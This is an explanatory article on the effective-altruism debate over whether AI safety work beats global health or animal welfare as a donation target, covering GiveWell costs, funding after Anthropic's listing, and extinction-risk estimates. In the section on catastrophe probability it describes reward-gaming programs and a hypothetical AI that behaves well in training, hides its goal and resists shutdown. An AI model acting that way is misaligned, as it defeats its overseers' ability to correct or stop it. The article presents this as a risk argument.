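# Is AI safety research the most cost-effective use of donations? The debate within effective altruism

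## What does it mean to call a donation the most cost-effective?

Effective altruism is a philosophy and a loosely organised movement whose followers try to do as much good as they can with the money and time they give away. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, encourages people to "combine compassion and care with evidence and reason" when deciding how to help others. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) quotes that definition before arguing against the movement. Many followers now hold that an extra donation does the most good when it pays for work to prevent catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Others would spend it on the health of very poor people or on farmed animals, and some deny that any one field should have all the money. More money has been at stake in this disagreement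 since November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic listed on the stock market. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares.

Effective altruism's founding argument dates from 1972, when the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that if a passer-by ought to ruin a set of clothes to save a drowning child, then people in rich countries ought to make larger sacrifices to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. His argument didn't settle which charities save lives, or at what price. According to an AFP explainer in The Standard, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do, at a time when charity raters looked mostly at overheads and executive pay. Two years later, the Oxford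 philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. It began with 23 people and now has about 12,000 members, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026); Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was the 43rd to join, though he says he is not part of the effective altruism movement.

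Concern about AI entered effective altruism partly through the rationalists, a related online community that gathered around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and his warnings that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Effective altruists call a broad field of giving a "cause area". The movement now has three large ones: global health (including poverty), animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks, which include AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

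### The average dollar and the next one

A charity's average cost-effectiveness is all the good it has done divided by all the money it has spent. A donor can affect only what happens with the next dollar, and the good that dollar does is the charity's marginal cost-effectiveness. Competent grantmakers fund their best opportunities first, so the next dollar tends to do less good than the average dollar. GiveWell, for example, scores possible grants as multiples of its own benchmark. It reports that in 2025 it generally considered grants that scored at least 8 times the benchmark, and that the money it granted averaged about 16 times. If an extra donation funds a grant near the 8-times minimum, it does about half as much good per dollar as the average.

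"Best cause", "best charity" and "best next dollar" are three different claims. To call AI safety the best cause is to rank the whole field above others, usually on the size of the problem and the promise of typical projects. To call a charity the best is to judge one organisation's record and plans. A claim about the next dollar concerns what an organisation would do with additional money. A malaria charity with an unmatched record may already have all the money it can use this year, and the field that most deserves attention may still contain many projects that achieve nothing.

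Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares causes, points out that donors fund specific interventions, such as bednets, lobbying for cage-free laws, or biosecurity research, rather than a whole cause area like "global health". Interventions within one cause area differ dramatically in what they achieve per dollar. Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life* explains that experts in global health see a far larger gap between top and average charities than the factor of about one and a half that many people imagine.

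### What a life costs at GiveWell's charities

Donors who compare causes usually start from GiveWell's estimate of what it costs to save a life. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, puts the cost between $3,500 and $5,500 for four programmes. Each programme's figure is an average over the money GiveWell directed to it in 2022–2024.

| Programme and charity | Cost of the immediate output | Average cost per life saved | GiveWell's rating of the evidence |
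|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements (Helen Keller Intl) | about $2 per child per year | $3,500 | very strong |
| Seasonal malaria medicine (Malaria Consortium) | about $7 per child protected | $4,000 | exceptionally strong |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccines (New Incentives) | about $146 per infant vaccinated | $4,500 | exceptionally strong |
| Malaria nets (Against Malaria Foundation) | about $6 per net | $5,500 | exceptionally strong |

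Saving a life with malaria medicine costs $4,000, although the medicine itself costs $7, because nearly all the children who receive it would have lived anyway. The higher figure reflects counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with a donation and what would have happened without it. GiveWell (2024) gives the example of a $3,000 donation for malaria medicine in Nigeria. At $1.37 a course, the money buys 2,189 monthly courses, enough to protect 498 children through the high-transmission season. Without the medicine, malaria would kill about 4.1 children a year in the protected population (which includes some older children, since treating the young slows transmission), and about 2.9 of those deaths would fall in the season. GiveWell estimates that the medicine prevents 46% of these seasonal deaths, or 1.3 deaths.

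GiveWell then lowers its estimate to 1.0 life saved for the $3,000, because it expects its money to lead other funders to move some of theirs from malaria medicine to other programmes. This is an example of crowding out, which effective altruists also call funging, where a donation leads another funder to give less to the same recipient. The estimate therefore depends both on what would have happened to the children without the donation and on what the other funders would have done.

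The evidence behind the benchmark is good by the standards of charity, but less direct than a dollar figure suggests. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2018) cites seven randomised controlled trials that give strong evidence that the medicine reduces malaria cases. The trials were too small to detect an effect on deaths from all causes, so the number of lives saved has to be estimated from the malaria cases prevented. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) adds that an observational study of large-scale programmes found smaller effects than the trials, and that drug resistance may make the medicine less effective as its use spreads.

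GiveWell also expects the cost of saving a life to rise over time. The figures in the table cover only its four top charities, which received 29% of the $427 million it directed in 2025. $5,000 per life saved is a reasonable round number for donors to use, though the next dollar probably buys somewhat less than the average one did.

### Small chances of large effects

Donations for malaria medicine produce fairly predictable results. A grant for research, or for a campaign to change a law, may produce nothing or a great deal. Effective altruists compare these options by their expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 10 lives.

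Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker that funds work in all three cause areas, reasons this way. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, quotes its staff member Dylan Matthews on the Jones Act, an American law that restricts shipping between US ports to American vessels. The grantmaker's global health and wellbeing teams require each dollar to produce 1,000 units of benefit, measured on their own scale. At that bar, Matthews writes, they would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the act ten years early. This implies that they value early repeal at about 170 billion units, because a 1% chance of that is worth 1.7 billion units, or 1,000 per dollar. The grant would meet their bar despite a 99% chance of failure.

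The same reasoning, with far larger stakes, supports giving to reduce existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. AI safety research is technical and empirical work on making advanced AI systems behave as intended and on measuring their dangers. AI safety work includes that research as well as policy, advocacy and training meant to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. The distinction matters to donors because an argument that AI is the gravest risk of the century supports AI safety work as a whole, and a further argument is needed to show that an extra dollar helps most when it goes to research.

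### Why the units do not convert by themselves

Global health charities count lives saved or disability-adjusted life years averted, where each such year is a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Animal charities can count years of suffering averted. People who work on existential risk count percentage points of risk removed, or hundredths of a point. A donor can't determine by measurement how many of one unit are worth one of another.

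Even within global health, comparing donations means weighing different kinds of benefit against each other. Children who escape malaria may earn more as adults, and GiveWell estimated that this benefit made up 20% to 35% of the total it modelled for malaria medicine in Nigeria. To calculate that share, it had to decide how much extra income is worth as much as a child's life. GiveWell lists such values in a public workbook and invites users who disagree to copy the file and enter their own.

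Comparisons between species depend much more on the donor's value judgement. A moral weight is the value given to a unit of one being's welfare relative to a human's, and biology can inform the choice of weight but doesn't settle it. Rethink Priorities offers donors a questionnaire in which the lowest setting above zero gives shrimps 0.1% of the human capacity for welfare, after adjusting for the chance that they feel anything. A commenter objected that one could reasonably go by the number of neurons, which would put shrimps at about one millionth. Suppose a grant spares each of a million shrimps a year of suffering. That is equivalent to sparing a thousand people a year of suffering if the weight is 0.1%, but only one person if it is one millionth.

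The estimated value of reducing extinction risk depends on whose lives are counted. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves about 80 million lives in expectation, counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today. Longtermists, who think improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, also count people not yet born, so they get vastly larger totals.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

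Full estimates are laborious, so effective altruists often begin with a screen. They ask how large a problem is (importance, or scale), how readily it yields to effort (tractability, or solvability) and how little others spend on it (neglectedness). With the right definitions the three multiply to give marginal cost-effectiveness:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
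- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

The percentages cancel in the product, and good done per extra dollar remains.

Suppose a hypothetical disease will kill 100,000 people, so solving 1% of the problem would save 1,000 lives. Suppose also that a 1% increase in spending would solve another 0.2% of the problem, saving 200 lives. If the world now spends $50 million on the disease, that increase would cost $500,000, or $2,500 per life saved. If the world already spent $5 billion and nothing else differed, a 1% increase would cost $50 million, or $250,000 per life saved, even though the disease would be just as deadly.

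In practice, people often score the three factors loosely and drop the units, which can lead to mistakes. For example, some problems attract little money because nothing works on them, so a high score for neglectedness can hide a tractability near zero. In *AI Safety*, a typical example of informal scoring, Effective Altruism New Zealand rates AI high on scale because the effects would be global and could affect the whole future, and high on neglectedness because far more money goes into making AI capable than into making it safe. The group is more guarded about solvability, saying that progress looks difficult and assessments vary widely, but that the field seems moderately tractable overall.

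The group quotes estimates of $1.06 to $1,200 per life saved in expectation for AI safety work, compared with about $4,500 for GiveWell's top charities. That would make AI safety about 4 to 4,200 times as cost-effective (the group's own upper figure, 4,480, does not follow from its inputs). The figures are old, and they rest on different kinds of evidence even though they share a unit. GiveWell's number is based on trials and mortality statistics, but no trial can show how much a research grant lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe.

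### Who favours what

Mowshowitz puts AI first, writing that it "has to be my central focus", though he also raises money for repeal of the Jones Act and says that other things matter too. People who share this priority generally accept that the evidence is thin but argue that the stakes make up for it.

Singer supports giving to global health. He told KSL that the new AI fortunes are "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to make an impact on extreme poverty. The Life You Can Save's *The Drowning Child Thought Experiment* ties that charity's mission to his 1972 argument, and the organisations it recommends work on poverty. The case for global health rests on evidence and on beneficiaries who are alive now. Large sums follow the same reasoning. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts Coefficient Giving's total commitments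 to GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028. Coefficient Giving also funds AI safety work, so its commitment shows confidence in GiveWell but does not show how it ranks causes.

Those who put animal welfare first point out that farms kill tens of billions of land animals a year, that donors spend little on them, and that a campaign that changes one company's or one country's rules can reach millions of animals. Their conclusion depends heavily on how much moral weight animals are given relative to humans. Takvim reports that animal welfare projects are among those Anthropic's employees favour.

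Rethink Priorities, which has built models comparing all three cause areas, argues for dividing donations among them. It doubts that any cause is clearly superior, because giving everything to one would require extremely high confidence about moral weights, the effects of actions and the right attitude to risk. It also cites diminishing returns, though that reason is stronger for large funders than for small ones. A donor with $1,000 will not exhaust any charity's best opportunities, and so needs another reason to split the gift, such as moral uncertainty.

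Effective altruists are divided in much the same way. The newest survey of their preferences, from 2024, drew about 1,850 responses on causes. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that around 70% of respondents rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and around 70% said the same of global health and poverty. The share giving the highest rating was 35% for AI risks, 30% for global health and 21% for animal welfare (respondents could give it to more than one cause). On average, respondents wanted 36.6% of the movement's resources to go to near-term work for humans, 35.0% to longtermist causes, 24.3% to near-term work for animals and 10.0% to other things. These shares add up to more than 100% because the surveyors averaged each category separately.

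Involvement in the movement predicted the answers better than anything else. Highly engaged respondents allocated 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human causes, while less engaged respondents allocated 29.7% and 45.8%. People who study the arguments may become more concerned about AI, or people already worried about AI may be more likely to stay in the movement, and a survey of this kind can't show which explanation is right. The survey also didn't cover where an additional dollar should go. A respondent who wants 35% of all resources to go to longtermist causes should send a new donation elsewhere if those causes already receive more than that.

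## How much money does AI safety already get, and how much more is coming?

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest charitable funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Reports from 2026 give different totals for its giving across all causes. *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published early that year in Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient, implies a total of about $4 billion. That November, KSL put the total at more than $8 billion since 2014.

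Ordinary grantmaking could hardly have doubled the total in nine months. KSL reports that Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July, but even if the later total includes that commitment, this would explain only about a quarter of the gap. The discrepancy remains unexplained. Both totals include money for malaria nets and cage-free campaigns as well as AI, so neither shows how much goes to AI safety.

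Figures for AI safety alone are less complete, and several are more than a year old. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in a single call for proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, recommended about $34 million in grants in its 2025 round, most of them related to AI. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, gave roughly $5 million to $10 million a year in the early 2020s. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors as well as running its own funds, so some of the money it moves also appears in other donors' totals.

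Governments have also begun to fund AI safety research. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models, launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers. By February 2026 the project had £27 million, part of it from companies and charities.

These sums total about $120 million, but they cover different periods and leave out much of Coefficient's giving, including its grants for AI policy and training. Charitable spending on AI safety work before the listing was probably in the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that is a guess from incomplete figures.

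The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI, could far outspend all of them. In October 2025 it announced a $25 billion commitment, with no deadline, split between health and "AI resilience", a broader term than AI safety. Its interests are wide-ranging. For example, it has since promised $60 million over three years for AI forecasting that helps smallholder farmers.

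### Other causes, and the companies themselves

Global health gets more of effective altruists' money than AI safety does. GiveWell directed $427 million in 2025 and expects that its 2026 grants may approach or exceed $1 billion. Coefficient told Transformer that it had raised over $300 million from outside donors in the last few years for global health and wellbeing. Farmed animals get much less than global health. On the usual estimates, all donors worldwide give at most a few hundred million dollars a year to protect them.

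AI companies also pay for safety research, but they don't report what they spend on it under any common definition. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) shows why the total would be hard to calculate. The company keeps its safety and interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside AI models) in the business because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. A method that stops a model from disobeying its users makes the model both safer and easier to sell. Counting such work as AI safety spending would make the field look less neglected, and the amount could easily exceed all the charitable grants.

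By any count, far more money goes into building AI than into AI safety. Some estimates put this year's spending on AI above $1 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Charitable spending of $300 million on safety would equal 0.03% of $1 trillion.

### Where the new money would come from

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that it sold 1.127 billion shares in the offering at $83 each, or $93.5 billion in total. Little of that will reach charities directly. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that existing holders sold 23.65 million shares, worth just under $2 billion, so nearly all the proceeds went to the company. The charitable money would come from shares that the founders, employees and company have kept.

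The listing price implied a fully diluted value of about $1.5 trillion, which includes shares that will be created if employees and others exercise their rights to them. Market capitalisation counts only existing shares. When the stock stood at $87.28, The Korea Times gave a fully diluted value of $1.6 trillion and a market capitalisation of $1.2 trillion. Comparing the $1.5 trillion at listing with a later market capitalisation will therefore understate how much the shares have risen.

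The largest pool is the 80% of their equity that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Early in 2026, when the company was valued at $380 billion, Transformer estimated that the same 80% was worth $37.8 billion, about a third as much.

Anthropic is also committing 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, citing TechCrunch, puts this at nearly 850 million shares. Anthropic's board can add another 2% of the company's shares each time its value rises 50% above a baseline. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported in October that the company had not yet disclosed the baseline. UA.News assumes it is the listing price, which puts the first threshold at about $124.50 a share. The stock closed at $126 on 4 December.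 If that assumption is right, the board could now add shares worth more than $40 billion, though it doesn't have to.

Anthropic employees have also pledged shares to charities of their choice. About half the staff take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The company matches each share from longer-serving employees with three of its own, and each share from newer staff with one. It has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimates that the employees' pledges are worth about $23 billion and the match about $53 billion, at a share price near $95.

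The table recalculates all four pools at three share prices, assuming that the number of shares in each stays the same.

| Pool | At the low of $73.85 (25 November) | At the listing price of $83 | At the close of $126 (4 December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' 80% pledge | $100 billion | $112 billion | $170 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | $63 billion | $71 billion | $107 billion |
| Employees' pledges | $18 billion | $20 billion | $31 billion |
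| Company match | $41 billion | $46 billion | $69 billion |
| Total | about $220 billion | about $250 billion | about $380 billion |

Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to public purposes, which would be $300 billion at the listing valuation. This is a little higher than the table suggests, as the published parts add up to about 17%.

In nine days, the total rose by about $160 billion on paper, several hundred times what philanthropists give to AI safety in a year. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives the low, and the German investor article *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) gives the December close. A charity that based its budget on one of these prices would have been badly wrong if the shares had sold at the other.

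### Pledged, transferred and spent

Before a share can fund a researcher's salary, its owner must promise it, become free to part with it, and transfer it to a charity or a charitable account. Someone must then decide on a grant. Most of the money in the table has only been promised.

The co-founders' pledge is public but not legally binding, so a founder who changed their mind could keep the shares. Dario Amodei sold more than 3.37 million shares, worth over $280 million, the day after trading began, according to *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). If the seven founders hold equal stakes, that is between 1% and 2% of his holding. He may or may not donate the proceeds.

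The Public Benefit Fund has a different weakness. It is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity, so the shares in it remain under the company's control, unlike shares given to an independent foundation. Anthropic says it chose this form so that it could adjust between different kinds of giving, and made the first 5% subject to stockholder approval.

Many of the employees' gifts pass through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity. The donor gives up the shares for good, usually gets the tax deduction at once, and recommends grants later. A transfer to such an account is much firmer than a pledge, because the donor can't take the money back. But American law sets no deadline for the grants, so the money may sit there for years before another charity receives any of it.

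Most employees can't yet transfer much anyway, because Anthropic has a lock-up, an agreement that stops insiders from selling shares for a set period after a listing. It ends in stages. Mint reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results. After that, they must use plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling.

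Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives the schedule for all the restricted shares. Up to 1.6 billion could become available within 76 days of the prospectus, including a release in mid-December. The largest single release, of up to 3 billion, comes after the first-quarter 2027 results or on the 180th day after the prospectus, whichever is earlier, so by about mid-May. KSL reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring. Some donors have started to act before then because they think a dollar is worth more while charities are still short of money.

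Large gifts may still come slowly after the shares can be sold. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, because they believe the technology brings extreme peril and great promise. Kumar Garg, whose group Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific projects, says that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

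The gifts made public so far are mostly for causes other than AI safety. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers, and gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco. At least one co-founder is about to donate to Trump Accounts, an American savings programme for children, according to the US Treasury Secretary.

### What share might go to AI safety?

Forecasters have mostly estimated how much AI wealth will go to charity, and said less about which charities will get it. Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, published the most widely shared figure in May 2026. She estimated from the valuations of leading American AI companies that they could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, nearly 90 times what GiveWell directed in 2025. KSL calls this "napkin math", which is fair, because the estimate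 depends on share prices and assumes that donors will give as much as they intend to.

In February 2026, Longterm Wiki, a largely machine-written reference site, tried to estimate only the money aligned with effective altruism. It valued the pledges at a company valuation of $350 billion, discounted them for the risk that they fail, and got $25 billion to $70 billion. Simply scaling that estimate to the listing valuation would give about $110 billion to $300 billion. Relying on that range would be unwise, because the site put employees' shares already committed through the matching programme at $20 billion to $40 billion, whereas TechCrunch's later figure for pledges and match together would have been worth only about $15 billion at the February valuation. The forecast also covers global health and animal welfare, so even an accurate one would not show the share for AI safety.

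Most of the evidence on that share concerns who the donors are. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to organisations linked with effective altruism. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But they are a tiny part of Anthropic's staff, which now numbers 5,300. The movement's surveys also show that people who attend such conferences are divided between causes.

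The Public Benefit Fund looks like a less promising source of money for AI safety charities. Anthropic says the Fund could make large donations to traditional nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or help workers. Anthropic keeps safety research inside the company and rules out using the Fund's equity for lobbying or political giving, which excludes part of AI policy work.

The donors' ties to Anthropic could also skew what they support within the field. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He has noted that the company's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review its safety claims. A reviewer that depends on such gifts has a reason to go easy on Anthropic, even if no donor asks it to. Transformer expects little of the money to reach groups such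 as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. The resulting funding gaps may matter a good deal to smaller donors.

The share of the co-founders' pledge that will go to AI safety work is unknown, and nothing published so far rules out 1%, 10% or 50%. Suppose they keep the pledge at the listing price and give the $112 billion away evenly over 20 years, or $5.6 billion a year. At 1%, the field would gain $56 million a year, about as much as a fairly large existing funder provides. At 10%, it would gain $560 million a year, probably more than all philanthropists give it now. At 50%, it would gain $2.8 billion a year and would have to find uses for roughly ten times its present budget.

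### The precedent of FTX

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the beginnings of AI safety to a small group of private donors. The investor Peter Thiel was the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000, and it became one of the first organisations to work on extinction risk from AI. Close ties to large donors helped the field grow quickly but have also left it dependent on those donors' fortunes.

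One of those fortunes belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and one of effective altruism's best-known supporters, who lost it in 2022. His foundation's Future Fund opened in February of that year to support work on the long-run future, including AI safety, and by September it said it had committed about $160 million. FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned, warning that many promised grants would probably never be paid, and charities that had hired or made plans based on those promises had to look for other money. Some that had already received grants had to return money, because the people handling the bankruptcy could reclaim it for FTX's creditors. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

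Unlike him, Anthropic's donors earned their wealth legally, through shares in a company with real products and revenue. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project and has written about the coming donations, points out that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back gifts already made from those shares. A charity that held only a pledge would still be at risk, much like a Future Fund grantee in October 2022.

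The new pledges are also less diverse than the number of donors suggests, because the donors all hold Anthropic stock. The seven founders and few thousand employees can make separate decisions, which protects the field if one of them loses interest, but a fall in the share price would shrink all their gifts together. But the shares will tend to be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI safety would have most use for the money.

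Cameron Meyer Shorb runs the Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds research on wild animal welfare. He told KSL that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and that he sees an outsize role for midsize donors. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that Coefficient "might grow a lot" in response to the new wealth, but that he doesn't expect it to be overwhelmingly dominant.

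## How is the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work estimated?

Nearly all estimates of how many lives a donation to AI safety work saves use some version of one formula. Counting only people alive today, it is:

lives saved per dollar = (probability of catastrophe × share of that probability the money removes × lives lost in a catastrophe) ÷ dollars spent

Suppose there is a 3% chance that AI kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the expected death toll is 240 million. If $1 billion of grants removes 1% of the risk, it saves 2.4 million lives in expectation, at about $417 each. GiveWell's top charities need about $5,000 to save a life, or twelve times as much. If the same $1 billion removes only 0.01% of the risk, it saves 24,000 lives in expectation, at about $41,700 each, and malaria medicine is about eight times as cost-effective. The grants match GiveWell's top charities if they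 save 200,000 lives in expectation, which requires removing about 0.083% of the risk.

Writers on the subject often say "reduce the risk by 1%" without making clear whether they mean 1% of the existing risk or one percentage point. If the risk is 3%, removing 1% of it lowers it to 2.97%. Lowering it by one percentage point, to 2%, would save about 33 times as many lives.

The figure of 8 billion lives is high, because an existential catastrophe needn't kill everyone. If only one such catastrophe in ten killed everyone and the rest killed nobody, the $417 would become $4,170. Some people alive today will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century. A small child saved from malaria also usually has more years left than the average person, so a comparison in years of life would favour malaria medicine somewhat more than a comparison in lives.

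### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Developers train AI systems by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, but it is hard to write down a measure that captures what people actually want. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives examples of what can go wrong. A program playing Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. Another program, trained to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level, still headed right after researchers moved the coin. People could correct these systems or switch them off. A much more capable system might work out that a shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal. It would then have reason to behave well in training and hide the goal until AI systems together could overcome any human response.

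Some forecasters quantify this argument by splitting it into steps. In 2020 Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10%, multiplying a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks) by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk before 2070 at more than 10%.

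*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, gives about a 12% chance of an AGI-related catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. Half of that comes from people losing control of an AI system, and half from other disasters that AGI might cause or worsen. A donor who funds research on keeping AI under control should perhaps use 6% in the formula rather than 12%.

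Other estimates come from asking many people. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues reported in 2023. In it, 89 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) and 80 specialists debated the risks before giving final answers. The superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the specialists at 3%. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other question in the tournament.

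AI researchers gave higher figures in a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. Their median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the exact question (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, estimated 25% in 2022.

Some of this spread exists because people answered different questions. Tournament participants estimated the chance of extinction by a fixed date, while surveys of AI researchers have also counted permanent and severe disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley note that in an earlier survey, machine learning researchers' answers also shifted implausibly when the surveyors made small changes to the wording. Specialists in AI risk may give high estimates partly because people who were already worried chose that field. All these figures are more than two years old, so none reflects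 what AI systems did in 2025 and 2026.

The table shows the cost per life saved if $1 billion removes 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of the risk, and the share it would have to remove to match $5,000 per life.

| Probability that AI kills everyone | Cost per life if $1 billion removes 1% of the risk | If it removes 0.1% | If it removes 0.01% | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $3,300 | $33,000 | $330,000 | 0.66% |
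| 3% (tournament specialists) | $417 | $4,170 | $41,700 | 0.083% |
| 10% (Ord) | $125 | $1,250 | $12,500 | 0.025% |
| 25% (Samotsvety) | $50 | $500 | $5,000 | 0.01% |

The highest probability is about 66 times the lowest. A donor who accepts the superforecasters' figure can still prefer AI safety, but only if they believe that spending $1 billion would remove at least two-thirds of 1% of the risk.

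### Are these probabilities good enough to act on?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can price the risk of fire because many houses have burned down, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Extinction from AI has no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so forecasters rely on judgement. A good record on elections or wars doesn't show that their judgement about extinction is sound. One would need to know the outcomes of hundreds of such forecasts to tell whether a forecaster's 1% should have been 0.1%.

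*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of how researchers estimate existential risks of all kinds, also calls such figures speculative. The tournament results support the objection too. Good evidence for a particular number should have brought two well-informed groups closer together than 0.38% and 3% after they debated the matter.

Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates don't have to be accurate, because the risk often only has to exceed some low value to justify action. This is a good answer when action is cheap or very effective. It is weaker for a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria medicine, because the level of risk that would justify a grant depends on how much of the risk the grant removes, which is harder to estimate than the risk itself.

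Others think that uncertainty is a reason to write the numbers down. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recommends stating the uncertainty as probability distributions, and gives the example of California's old offshore oil platforms, over which environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and public agencies had been deadlocked for decades. Once analysts introduced a model that set out the assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan, which the state then made law. But the parties to that dispute could inspect the platforms and cost each option, whereas a model of AI risk can show two people where they disagree without giving them a way to settle it.

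Donors who refuse to state a probability still rely on one. Someone who gives everything to malaria charities because they consider AI forecasts worthless is acting as though AI safety work falls below the break-even point, which is also a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about governments, which need reasons that most citizens could accept before they restrict what people do. Donors spending their own money don't have to meet that standard. The objection does rule out treating 3% as a measurement. It also makes break-even points more useful than single estimates, because a donor can judge whether the risk is above or below a threshold without claiming to know exactly what it is.

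### How much of the risk can money remove?

The Global Priorities Project, a group linked to effective altruism, made an early attempt to estimate the value of AI safety work. *How much does work in AI safety help the world* presents its online calculator, which estimates the chance that one extra person in the field averts a catastrophe. Users enter the total risk, the number of people who will be in the field when dangerous systems arrive, and the percentage of bad outcomes that doubling the field would avert. With inputs of 10%, 1,000 people and 5%, doubling the field removes half a percentage point of risk, so each of the 1,000 extra people accounts for a 1 in 200,000 chance of averting catastrophe.

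The Global Priorities Project expected its calculator's answers to be right to "within a few orders of magnitude" (factors of ten). Users had to supply the difficult inputs themselves. One commenter said he had been confused about the chance that joining the field would avert catastrophe, and was now confused about the total risk and the effect of doubling the field instead. The project also planned a fuller model of the marginal cost-effectiveness of extra resources, which would base some of its inputs on expert opinion and on how well people had foreseen the solutions to earlier problems.

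Hazem, a first-year university student choosing a career, built a more detailed calculator in 2026 on the same principle. It assumes that each doubling of cumulative research effort removes 5% of the risk (in a comment he gives the figure as 7%). He took the 5% from a commenter on an older forum post, who had suggested 5–10%, and he says that nobody has measured it. The other inputs include a 0.75% risk, about 15,000 researcher-years of past work in the field, and a 30% chance that a new researcher does work that nobody equally good would otherwise have done. With these inputs, a graduate who works for 3.6 years before AGI arrives does as much good as $13.6 million given to GiveWell's charities.

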